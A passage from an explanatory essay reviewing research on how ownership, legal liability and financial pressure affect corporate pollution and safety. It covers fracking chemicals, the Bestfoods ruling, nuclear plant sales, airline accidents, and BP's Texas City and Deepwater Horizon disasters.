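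Electric utilities allow a closer comparison, because Shive and Forster could adjust for how much electricity each one generated. Independent private utilities emitted about 17% less carbon dioxide than comparable listed ones. Adjusting for the age of the generators halved the gap, which was no longer statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Shive told Notre Dame's news service, in Roddel's *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*, that these private utilities are generally cooperatives or have other unconventional structures. A cooperative belongs to its customers, so its emissions are a poor guide to what would happen if a listed utility went private under a founder or a family.

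Independent private companies also faced about 0.23 fewer formal EPA enforcement actions a year than listed ones, or a tenth of a standard deviation. When Shive and Forster paired each private company with a listed one of similar size in the same industry, only the difference in court cases remained significant.

The study found no clear difference between companies owned by private equity and listed companies. But private equity owned only 2.3% of the companies with emissions data, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

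All of these comparisons are between different companies, so they don't rule out selection. Clean businesses may be more likely to stay private for reasons unrelated to how their owners treat the environment. The best check would follow companies that switch between private and listed ownership, as Gilje and Wittry did with coal mines. Only 21 companies in the emissions data switched. They generally emitted less while private, but Shive and Forster warn that many other things change at a company when it switches.

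The study offers little support for the idea that stock-market pressure causes the extra emissions. Listed companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to surprise earnings emitted more, but the link disappeared after controlling for other company characteristics. Companies that promised their executives large payouts if dismissed also emitted more, even though those executives had less reason to fear a bad quarter.

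### Toxic chemicals in fracking wells

Bellon (2022), in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner*, studied pollution from fracking, in which companies pump water and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. American operators report the ingredients used in each well to a public registry, which Bellon used to check 166,279 wells for nine toxic substances, including benzene and lead. About 27% of the wells used at least one. Using these substances is generally legal because fracking has been exempt from the federal drinking water law since 2005, but an operator can still face legal claims if the chemicals contaminate the surroundings.

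An owner who cares only about profit will weigh the cost of those claims against the savings. Suppose a toxic additive saves $50,000 per well but carries a 1% chance of contamination that would do $10m of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so an owner who expects to pay for all of it leaves the additive out. If enforcement is so weak that the owner expects to pay only a fifth, or $20,000, the additive is profitable. A less attentive owner might use the same recipe everywhere. Bellon argues that private equity firms push managers harder to maximise profit, so the companies they own should respond more strongly to differences in liability.

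He measured liability partly by how often each state took enforcement action against sites that handle hazardous waste. He then compared wells that the same company drilled in the same year in stricter and laxer states. After a buyout, the share of wells with a toxic chemical was 24.8 percentage points lower in the stricter states than in the laxer ones, relative to the same gap at other companies. The comparison adjusts for each well's immediate area, which should remove differences in rock and local suppliers.

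This method can't show whether buyouts reduce pollution overall. Suppose other companies use toxic chemicals at 30% of their wells in lax states and 25% in strict ones, a gap of 5 points. If a purchased company uses them at 30% and 10%, its gap is 20 points and the estimated effect is 15 points. The estimate would also be 15 points if the purchased company used them at 45% and 25%, but then the buyout would have increased their use in lax states and left it unchanged in strict ones. In a November 2021 draft, Bellon claimed that buyouts reduced toxic chemicals by 70% on average, but the abstracts of the later versions omit this claim.

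Other results also suggest caution about the size of the effect. With the share of Democratic voters as the measure of legal risk, the estimate is 52.2 points, nearly twice the average share of wells that used any toxic chemical. A share can't fall by more than its starting level, so either these wells started with unusually heavy use or much of the gap comes from increases in Republican states. Without an adjustment for each state's changes from year to year, the 24.8-point estimate shrinks to about 11 points.

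Bellon's stronger evidence comes from a change in expected regulation. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land and Native American reservations, announced fracking rules in 2015. A court blocked them before they took effect, and the Trump administration withdrew them in 2017. California and environmental groups sued in January 2018 to restore the rules, which made regulation more likely again. For a little over two years, operators on this land had less reason to expect new rules, while nothing changed for nearby wells outside it.

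In 2017, companies owned by private equity became 39.9 percentage points more likely to use a toxic chemical on the affected land, relative to their other wells and to other companies. Before 2015, such chemicals had been about as common on that land as elsewhere, and the gap had not been widening. The timing is hard to explain by selection, because the land's boundaries date from long before fracking. However, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because only 6.4% of all wells were on that land. If buyout-owned wells were spread in the same proportion, only about 400 to 500 of them would have been there over the whole period, and far fewer in 2017.

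Bellon also looked at contracts in which a private equity fund pays for a group of wells in return for a share of their income, without controlling the company. Companies with these contracts used toxic chemicals no less often in strict states. This suggests the fund's money alone doesn't change how a company drills. But the contracts also lack a buyout's debt and deadline for selling the company, so the result doesn't show that control makes the difference.

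In the version published in 2025, Bellon limits the conclusion to buyouts of companies that were already private, so it doesn't cover fund takeovers of listed polluters. The conclusion is consistent with Shive and Forster's results. Greenhouse gases carried little legal risk in the years they studied, and companies owned by private equity emitted about as much as listed companies, and more than independent private ones.

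### The Bestfoods ruling

Neither study fully separates the effect of ownership from the effect of liability. The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* changed the liability of some owners while they kept the same plants.

The case began at a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. In 1965 the food company CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy the plant, which continued to pollute the soil and groundwater. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt five years later. According to the ruling on FindLaw, state officials then found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. The federal government expected the clean-up to cost tens of millions of dollars and sued CPC and others to recover the money.

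A 1980 law known as Superfund makes the "owner or operator" of a toxic site pay to clean it up, but it doesn't explain when a parent company counts as an operator of its subsidiary's site. Some federal appeals courts held parents responsible if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud.

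The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a parent company isn't liable for a subsidiary's pollution just because it controls the subsidiary. The parent is liable if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting facility itself, for example by sending its own staff to manage the waste. A private equity fund can control a company by appointing its directors and approving its budget, which are normal oversight and don't make a parent liable.

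Cleaning up one of the most serious Superfund sites costs $43m on average. If a subsidiary has only $20m of assets, a parent company protected from its liabilities can lose at most $20m, so it has less reason to pay for prevention, like the chemical plant's owner in the first section.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used the ruling as a natural experiment. About half of the plants in their data were in regions where the ruling gave parent companies more protection, and the rest were in regions where parents already had that protection. They followed each plant's toxic releases into the ground from 1994 to 2003. Their main comparisons adjust for trends in each chemical and are between plants with the same parent in the same year, so a company-wide change of strategy can't explain the results.

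In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1998. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes a regional cause, such as a stronger economy, less likely.

The percentage is a rough guide, because about 85% of the records show no ground pollution. But pollution also rose among plants that were already releasing waste into the ground. The result doesn't depend on any one region, but there are only eleven regions, which makes its statistical significance less reliable.

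The affected plants also became 15 to 17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment didn't clearly change, which suggests that they polluted more because they spent less on prevention, rather than because they produced more. The increase in pollution was concentrated at subsidiaries with weak finances, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. The share of subsidiaries with a poor record of paying their bills also rose by about one percentage point, from 4.3%.

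Ownership still affected how strongly companies responded. Ground pollution rose by about 17% at plants with listed parents. Akey and Appel suggest that executive pay may be one reason, because pollution rose more at companies whose executives stood to gain from greater swings in the share price. Stock options reward such swings because they pay off when the price rises and cost the executive nothing extra when it collapses.

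Lenders' liability may matter too. A 1996 law reduced the risk that lenders would have to clean up polluted property pledged to them as collateral. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, a 2026 working paper by Bellon, found that companies whose lenders gained this protection polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, with little change in production. The companies' own liability had not changed, so their lenders had apparently been pressing them to be careful when the lenders faced more liability themselves. The study of loan covenants in the previous section found that lenders made workplaces more dangerous, so lenders may protect safety only when they expect to pay for the harm.

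### Companies short of money

A company that would save money by preventing pollution may still lack the cash to do it. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied three events that changed how much money listed American companies had, much as Cohn and Wardlaw did for injuries. Companies released fewer toxic chemicals when money became easier to get. A shortage of money raised pollution most where enforcement and outside monitoring were weak.

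The companies also seem to have spent their limited money where the law was strictest. Areas that fail national air quality standards face closer monitoring, and Xu and Kim report that toxic releases there were 30% lower on average. That gap could reflect other differences between polluted and clean areas, but the companies also shifted pollution-control money towards the polluted ones. These companies were publicly listed, so owners don't need private equity's incentives to treat strict and lax places differently.

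Other researchers found similar results by studying different events. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, found that toxic emissions fell at companies that benefited more from a change in monetary policy. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, found the same pattern when states passed laws that made borrowing easier.

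Access to debt can reduce pollution, even though Shive and Forster found that the largest emitters released more when they had more debt. A company with little debt can borrow to replace a leaking tank, while one that has borrowed to the limit may have to leave it. Bellon's findings on wells fit this explanation, since the use of toxic chemicals rose as companies approached bankruptcy, peaked in the year they filed and then fell. A buyout could raise or lower pollution, because it adds debt but also gives the company an owner who may be able to supply more cash.

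### Selling the polluting asset

An owner who doesn't want to pay for a clean-up can sell the asset to somebody less able to pay. Suppose an old oil well will earn another $60,000 and then cost $100,000 to plug. A company that will have to plug it loses $40,000 by keeping it. A small operator that has deposited only $10,000 towards the clean-up, and expects to go bankrupt before plugging the well, can make $50,000. Both companies gain from a sale, even if the buyer runs the well no better. Their combined gain is the $90,000 of plugging costs that the public must pay.

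Owners with the least to lose may therefore pay the most for the dirtiest assets. High Country News reported in 2023 that oil companies often sell poorly performing wells to financially weaker operators instead of plugging them. It cited a 2019 government finding that 99% of federal oil and gas leases had deposits or guarantees too small to cover the full cost of cleanup. Public Citizen, a campaign group, argues in *Private Profits, Public Risks* that private equity firms have often used bankruptcy to escape such costs. To show that private equity makes the problem worse, researchers would have to compare how often wells owned by private equity firms and wells owned by others end up abandoned.

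A company can still be sued over a factory's pollution after selling the business. The government sued CPC over pollution at Muskegon 17 years after CPC sold its subsidiary there. Sellers who expect this have a reason to keep the site clean and to choose a buyer that can pay for cleanup. The Bestfoods ruling weakened that incentive for parent companies that stay out of a plant's daily operations.

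Plant sales can also distort comparisons between kinds of owner. If a listed company sells a private company a plant that emits 1m tonnes a year, listed companies' emissions fall and private companies' emissions rise, but total emissions stay the same. Sales in that direction make private owners look worse, so they can't explain why Shive and Forster found lower emissions at independent private companies.

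### Liability or ownership

Bellon argues that liability can explain why studies of private equity conflict, because injured workers and diners with food poisoning have clearer legal claims than nursing home patients do. Research on pollution gives this argument good support. Akey and Appel found that plants became dirtier when only their parent companies' liability changed, and Bellon, like Xu and Kim, found that companies were more careful where the law was stricter.

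Liability explains the workplace injury findings less well. An injured worker can make much the same claim whoever owns the company, yet injuries fell after buyouts of listed companies but not of private ones. The law may determine whether safety is profitable, but some difference between the previous owners must explain why only some companies still had safety improvements to make.

Hospitals are also a problem for the theory, because falls and infections among patients became more common after buyouts even though Medicare penalises hospitals for both. A supporter could answer that the penalties were too small. To test that answer, researchers need to measure liability beforehand, as Bellon did with state enforcement records. If they decide that liability was low only after seeing the harm, no result can count against the theory.

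Emissions can also rise when liability hasn't changed. Kang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, found that toxic emissions rose after court decisions made it harder for chief executives to move to rival companies. The rise was especially large where the chief executive was at risk of being fired, and companies with larger increases also improved their financial results. Executives with fewer chances to move apparently cut pollution control to protect their jobs.

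The most direct test would track plants' total emissions before and after a buyout, in states that researchers had already classified as strict or lax. If liability is the main influence, emissions should fall in the strict states and rise in the lax ones. If they rose by similar amounts in both, the kind of owner would matter more than the law.

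## Nuclear plants and airlines

Nuclear plant operators and airlines have a financial reason to protect safety, even if they would never pay for all the harm of a disaster. A reactor that malfunctions may shut down within seconds, and its owner cannot sell electricity from it until it restarts. An airline that has a crash loses an aircraft and may lose customers. A factory, by contrast, can often keep running while it pollutes a river.

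### Reactors that utilities sold

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all US power reactors. State regulators let them charge prices that covered their costs plus a return on their investments. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and between 1999 and 2007 utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers, which sell electricity at market prices. The sales changed how a reactor's owner made money, so they are a good test of how the profit motive affects safety, but not of how debt or holding periods affect it.

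Suppose a plant produces 2,000 megawatts, the market price is $60 per megawatt-hour and fuel costs $7. An unplanned ten-day shutdown costs the owner about $25m in profit, because it still has to pay staff and most other costs. If an inspection programme costs $1m a year and cuts the annual chance of such a shutdown from 10% to 5%, it saves about $1.3m a year on average, so an owner that sells at market prices will want the programme. A regulated utility can usually charge its customers for both the inspections and the replacement electricity, so it gains little from the programme.

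However, an owner that sells at market prices also keeps whatever it saves by cutting maintenance. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses a difference-in-differences method to compare the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept. It examines unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, workers' radiation exposure, and escalated enforcement, which is the regulator's response to more serious violations. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Hausman cautions in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare, but adds that they held up when she varied the method.

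The new owners also ran their reactors more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. A reactor that runs more has more chances to malfunction, which makes the fall in malfunctions more impressive. But operators refuel and do much of their maintenance during outages, so shorter outages could mean they skipped some work. The fall in malfunctions is evidence against that. The fall in radiation exposure is less informative, since workers probably receive much of their dose during outages and would receive less in shorter ones anyway.

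The improvement may also be smaller than Hausman estimated. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the results for unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, the effect of the sales was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman published a comment on their paper in the same volume. Lei and Tsai's criticism weakens the case that the sales made reactors safer, but it isn't evidence that the sales made them more dangerous.

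Market prices may not be the only reason American reactors run well. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that American reactors were substantially more reliable than those in other highly developed economies, even ones that had reformed earlier. Another possible reason is that the American sales also concentrated the industry. Davis and Wolfram report that three companies came to control a third of US nuclear capacity, and experienced operators may have brought better methods to the plants they acquired.

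### Meltdowns and postponed repairs

None of the four measures counts meltdowns. Hausman presumes that the measures rise and fall with the risk of a disaster, but even if the sales had tripled a risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, the 48 reactors would most likely have gone a decade without a disaster.

Some safety equipment also does nothing to prevent ordinary shutdowns. Suppose a backup pump costs $1m a year and cuts the annual chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If a meltdown would do $100bn of harm, the pump prevents $5m of expected harm a year. An owner with $5bn to lose saves only $250,000 a year in expected losses, so it won't buy the pump. This is Shavell's problem again, and the threat of lost output doesn't solve it, because the plant runs as well without the pump.

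A regulator can solve this problem by shutting down plants that lack the pump. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at each plant. If they had even a 10% chance each year of noticing the missing pump and closing the plant for ten days, the owner would expect to lose $2.5m a year without the pump. Hausman says her explanation depends heavily on the regulator having this power, and that the results might not hold under weaker rules.

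Reactors have had long safety shutdowns, but the regulator, the NRC, has not always been strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, counted 27 reactors that had shut down over two decades for safety problems that took a year or more to fix. A year's shutdown would cost a 1,000-megawatt reactor about $460m at the prices in the example. Another report by the group (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019) notes that the NRC reported 14 "near-misses" in 2012, events that raised the chance of a meltdown at least tenfold. The group also criticises a 2001 decision that let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running in an unsafe condition. A review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had shut down five operating plants in 25 years but had let others with similar problems keep running.

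The cost of a shutdown can also make an owner less careful. Suppose engineers suspect a crack that has a 5% chance of forcing a 30-day shutdown before the next refuelling. Closing the plant for ten days to check costs $25m, while waiting has an expected cost of about $4m in lost output. An owner who considers only lost output will wait, even if the crack could cause a serious accident. The prospect of losing output therefore encourages cheap precautions while the plant is running but discourages stopping it to investigate.

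Hausman gives another exception, a plant that is about to close. It has little future output to protect, so its owner may skip repairs. An owner about to sell a plant has a similar incentive only if the buyer can't find out which repairs the owner has skipped.

An NRC-commissioned study looked for lessons in American aviation and railways and in British nuclear power. It concluded that deregulation can be compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safety also helps productivity, but that nobody should take this for granted.

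### Airline profits and accidents

The US government deregulated airlines in 1978, and critics worried that price competition would leave less money for safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found no increase in accident risk after deregulation, but did find that less profitable airlines had more accidents.

The study covers 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It counts an event as an accident if someone died or was seriously injured, or if the aircraft suffered substantial damage. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, of which 0.17 were fatal. Rose estimated the number an airline should expect as

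expected accidents = D × exp(β₀ + β₁M + other terms)

where D is the number of flights in thousands and M is the previous year's operating margin, or profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Using the previous year's margin prevents the cost of an accident from making the same year's profits look like its cause. The other terms include the length of flights, experience, and the general improvement in safety over time.

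The estimate of β₁ is −0.97, so accidents are less common after profitable years. A margin 7.6 points higher (one standard deviation) is associated with an accident rate about 7% lower, for instance 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is only marginally significant, and it could also arise if good managers make airlines both safer and more profitable. To check, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes any lasting difference in management. The estimated effect was then larger and more precise.

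A lingering problem, such as poor training, could still have caused an accident that cut profits one year and then another accident the next. However, an airline with more accidents than the model predicted in one year was only slightly more likely to have more than predicted in the next, so this probably explains little of the result. Rose also cites Evans (1989), who studied 105 airlines and got nearly identical but less precise estimates.

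Rose then divided the airlines by size and repeated the analysis with incidents, which are hazardous events that don't cause serious harm. The incident data cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The table shows what the estimates imply for a ten-point fall in operating margin, such as from 5% to −5%, when each airline is compared with its own average.

| Flights a year | Airlines in the accident data | Change in accidents | Change in reported incidents |
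|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | 32% more | 52% more |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | 20% more | 31% more |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | 7% more (could be chance) | 7% fewer |

The differences between the three groups in the accident data could be due to chance. The differences in the incident data are much too large for that, but airlines don't report every incident. If the data were complete, international flights would have had only 1 to 5% as many incidents as comparable domestic ones, and Rose suspects that many went unreported. If struggling airlines report fewer of their incidents, the true effect of low profits is larger than the table shows. It would be smaller if they report more of them, but that seems less likely.

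### Why small airlines differ

Small airlines may have more trouble borrowing in a bad year, so they have to cut spending. A large airline can more easily raise money or use its reserves. This fits Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that workplace injuries rose when companies ran short of cash.

Passengers and regulators also learn less from a small airline's record. At 3.42 accidents per million flights, an airline with 50,000 flights a year would average one accident about every six years. Its risk could double without anyone noticing for a long time. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would average 1.7 accidents a year, so a doubling would show up much sooner. Passengers could then go elsewhere, and insurers could charge more. Rose adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may supervise large carriers more closely, and suggests that it could use the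 pattern to decide where to send more inspectors.

The study left out commuter carriers and most regional airlines, so its "small" airlines were still fairly large. The results may therefore understate the effect of financial trouble on the smallest companies, but nobody can tell from these data.

Evidence about debt is harder to interpret than evidence about profits. In *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) set out to measure how airlines' financial structure affects safety. "Moral hazard" means taking less care because somebody else bears part of the loss. Dionne and colleagues noted that theorists had written about it for years without strong evidence of how much it matters in practice. Rose's American data give mixed results. When profits covered less of the interest bill, incidents were more common at medium-sized airlines, as Shavell and Myers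 would predict, but less common at small airlines, which Rose found hard to explain.

A later study complicates the finding about profits too. Peter Madsen of BYU, which announced the study in December 2011, compared the profits of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 with goals based on each airline's recent performance. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its goal, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. Airlines close to their goals had the most accidents, perhaps because managers strained to reach those goals. Caskey and Ozel suspected the same of companies that only just met analysts' forecasts.

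Madsen's results differ from Rose's partly because the two studies measure financial performance differently. An airline that loses the same amount every year is on target by Madsen's measure but in poor financial health by Rose's. But the results also conflict when an airline's margin suddenly drops from 5% to −5%, where Rose's estimates predict more accidents and Madsen's predict fewer. The studies cover different decades, and Madsen's includes many more airlines. For now, there is reasonable evidence that financial pressure affects airline safety, but not that each further loss makes an airline more dangerous.

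### How nursing homes differ

When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, its owner and the regulator know at once. Poor care in a nursing home is much harder to see. Many patients are already very ill, so a single death is weak evidence of poor care. Inspectors work at nuclear plants every day but visit nursing homes only occasionally, so a home that is short of staff on most nights may have enough on the day they come.

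The most important difference is probably in revenue. A closed reactor earns nothing, while a nursing home with too few assistants can keep its beds full and collect the same payment for each patient. Hospitals are in between, because Medicare penalises some kinds of harm but keeps paying for most of the care.

Frequent inspection doesn't seem to be enough without a threat to revenue. Coal mines were also inspected regularly, yet Gilje and Wittry found more violations when listed companies owned them. The additional violations were mainly ones unlikely to cause an accident, and a mine could probably commit them without losing much production.

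Even a threat to revenue may not keep a company safe if it is short of money. Airlines are closely regulated and their accidents are very public, but Rose still found that smaller airlines had more accidents after unprofitable years.

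## BP: Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Unlike the struggling airlines Rose studied, BP's Texas City refinery made a profit of over $1bn in 2004, more than any other BP refinery. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. BP was a large listed company, so neither a private equity fund's deadline nor a buyout's debt can explain the accident.

The fullest account of the Texas City explosion is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Investigators conducted 370 interviews and reviewed over 30,000 documents, which let them trace some of the faulty equipment to particular budget decisions.

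### The tower and the vent

Workers were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid in for over three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room's display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Managers had known the level gauge was faulty but started the unit without repairing it. The tower had no device to stop the flow automatically if the level rose too high.

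The liquid overflowed into a drum with a 113-foot vent stack, a 1950s design that opened straight to the air. A safer system would have caught the liquid in a large vessel and burned the remaining gas in a flare. Liquid shot out of the top of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 of the dead were contractors working in or near trailers, some of which were as close as 121 feet to the drum.

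The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and the refinery's owners had turned down several chances to replace it with a safer system. Amoco, which owned the refinery until its merger with BP, rejected a $400m project in 1993 that would have removed all such stacks. In 1997 it replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own safety standard called for a flare or a closed system.

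Another chance came in 2002, when engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether its pipe should be large enough to serve this one too. A smaller pipe would save $150,000. The refinery's manager chose the smaller pipe, as originally planned, and told staff to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases." Connecting the unit would have cost more than $150,000, which was only the saving on pipe, but the explosion caused losses of more than $1.5bn.

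The refinery also cut spending on staffing and training. In 1999 it merged two control-room jobs into one. The operator in that job on the day of the explosion had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Between 1998 and 2004 the refinery halved its training budget to $1.4m and cut its training staff from 28 to 8. Operators had no simulator for practising emergencies. The head of training said afterwards that the cost of the accident would have bought several simulators for every unit on the site.

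### Who ordered the cuts

After the merger in 1999, BP's chief executive, John Browne (named in EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*), told the company's businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining told his managers that the figure was more a directive than a loose target. One refinery's manager considered a cut that large unsafe after a decade of earlier cuts and refused to make it in full. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in one year.

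In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked Texas City to cut its 2005 investment budget by another 25%. The refinery's manager objected and won back less than half of the money.

The decline had begun under Amoco. In a 2002 analysis, BP found that capital spending at the refinery had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending by 41% during the 1990s. It blamed the lower maintenance spending for the plant's poor condition. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that an across-the-board cut was particularly imprudent when some of the plants BP had just acquired were so old.

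By 2004, Texas City's problems went beyond a low maintenance budget. The refinery had raised maintenance spending by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase was spent on breakdowns. An industry benchmark showed that it was already spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so managers set a goal of cutting that spending by 25%. Yet the same benchmark ranked it 79th out of 82 American refineries for equipment availability. Neglect can make a plant more expensive to maintain, so its maintenance spending can look wasteful when it is most needed.

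### Everyday injuries and explosions

BP also paid for an outside review of its five American refineries on the Chemical Safety Board's advice. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five. It concluded that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions.

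The two kinds of safety require different precautions. Handrails, seat belts and careful lifting prevent most everyday injuries, but keeping a tower from overflowing takes working gauges, inspected pipes and operators who know what to do when a reading makes no sense. In 2004 a programme at Texas City recorded 48,000 observations of workers' behaviour, but it didn't usually examine equipment or management.

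The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Texas City's injury rate improved while its process safety got worse. In July 2004 the refinery told a visiting executive that its injury rate was the lowest ever. But leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79% over the same period.

BP based 50% of bonuses on cost targets and 10% on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure, so no part of the bonus depended on leaks or overdue inspections. Until 2003, BP had counted the completion of process safety tasks. The refinery's process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since BP dropped it from the formula.

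Three workers died at the Texas City refinery in 2004, and its 2005 business plan warned that someone would probably be killed there within 18 months. BP's refining executives considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever, and thanked them for efforts that had raised everyone's bonus.

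According to the Baker panel, other companies used injury rates in the same way. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, did too, concentrating its inspections on sites with many injuries. Before the explosion, it had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. Cohn and colleagues also relied on injury rates in their study of buyouts.

### The dispute over cost at Texas City

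The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure had damaged process safety at Texas City. Its members approved the report 5–0 (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). BP disagreed with parts of the report, and a spokesman said the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as root causes (EHS Today).

The Baker panel found that BP "tended to have a short-term focus" and had not always given process safety enough resources. It said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs, and its terms of reference told it not to assign blame for past events. Two news reports on the same day went further than the panel, in opposite directions. UPI (2007) reported that BP had failed to ensure safety because it cared more about cutting costs. CNN Money's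 *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence that BP deliberately skimped on safety.

The Chemical Safety Board has the better evidence on the vent, training and staffing, because internal documents gave cost as a reason for many of the decisions. Cost is a weaker explanation for where the trailers were parked, since parking them farther away would probably have cost little. Doing so might have saved all 15 lives.

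BP could also have weakened safety without anyone deciding to. A chief executive who tells every business to cut costs by 25% leaves plant managers to choose which inspections to cancel, often without knowing what their colleagues have already cut.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later BP had a worse accident in offshore drilling, which the Baker panel's review of refineries hadn't covered. On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 crew members (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011). Federal scientists later estimated that the well had leaked 53,000 to 62,000 barrels of oil a day until mid-July, according to MIT Sloan (2024).

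BP was in charge of the well. It rented the rig and most of the crew from Transocean and hired Halliburton to cement the well. The project was almost six weeks late and more than $58m over budget, and each further day cost BP about $1m.

The crew was sealing the well so that another rig could return to it later. Until the cement at the bottom sets and seals, the weight of the drilling mud holds back the oil and gas. The National Commission listed decisions that raised the risk of a blowout while potentially saving time. The table gives six of them.

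| Decision | Why it was risky | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralisers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the hole | The cement could set unevenly | BP |
| Pumping the cement without waiting for test results that showed it was stable | The cement could fail to seal | Halliburton, perhaps with BP |
| Sending home the crew that could have checked the cement | Nobody tested the seal this way | BP |
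| Replacing heavy mud with seawater before adding a second cement plug | Less weight held back the oil and gas | BP |
| Not investigating an abnormal pressure test | The abnormal result was a sign of a leak | BP, perhaps with Transocean |
| Doing other jobs while pumping out the mud | The crew could more easily miss gas entering the well | Transocean, perhaps with BP |

The commission criticized BP's team for having no formal system for checking whether a cheaper or faster method was equally safe. It did not object to choosing such a method if it was. The commission also found that the risks had added up to something "unreasonably large and avoidable," as quoted in ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*.

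Suppose a well has three independent barriers, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. All three would fail in 1 well in 1,000. An engineer who drops one barrier to save a day raises the risk to 1 in 100. If a colleague unknowingly drops a second, the risk rises to 1 in 10, while each of them thinks two barriers remain.

The rig also had an excellent record on everyday injuries, having gone seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig when it exploded.

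### Cost as a motive at Macondo

Investigators disagreed about motive again. Two months after the explosion, a congressional committee told BP in a letter that the company appeared to have made several risky decisions "for economic reasons" (quoted in Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*). In November 2010 Fred Bartlit, the National Commission's chief counsel, told a hearing that his team had found no case of anyone knowingly putting money ahead of safety. In its final report, the commission said only that many of the decisions had saved the companies time and money, whether or not anyone intended that.

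These positions conflict less than they seem to. Sending home the cement-testing crew saved BP a fee of about $128,000 as well as rig time. An engineer who thinks the cement is fine will see the test as a waste of money, and won't feel that skipping it trades safety for savings. Pressure to finish could still affect how readily he decides that the cement is fine.

Cost does not explain some of the other mistakes well. BP paid for the rig by the day, so a delay cost BP money but earned Transocean more. Transocean's crew still accepted the abnormal pressure test and missed later signs of gas in the well. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) adds that nobody acted on evidence that valves near the bottom of the well had probably failed to seal. Noticing that evidence would have cost nothing, although acting on it might have taken time.

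### Pressure from shareholders

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traces the budget cuts at Texas City to BP's senior executives and not to demands from shareholders. It also describes a strategy of limiting investment in refining because the business was volatile. Investors may well have wanted steadier profits and lower costs after the merger, but that is an inference.

BP's own rules required the chief executive to consider how the health and safety consequences of his actions would affect "long-term shareholder value." But he could act only on what he knew, and the report he received on refining in 2004 praised "real advancements" in safety without mentioning Texas City's three major accidents or three deaths.

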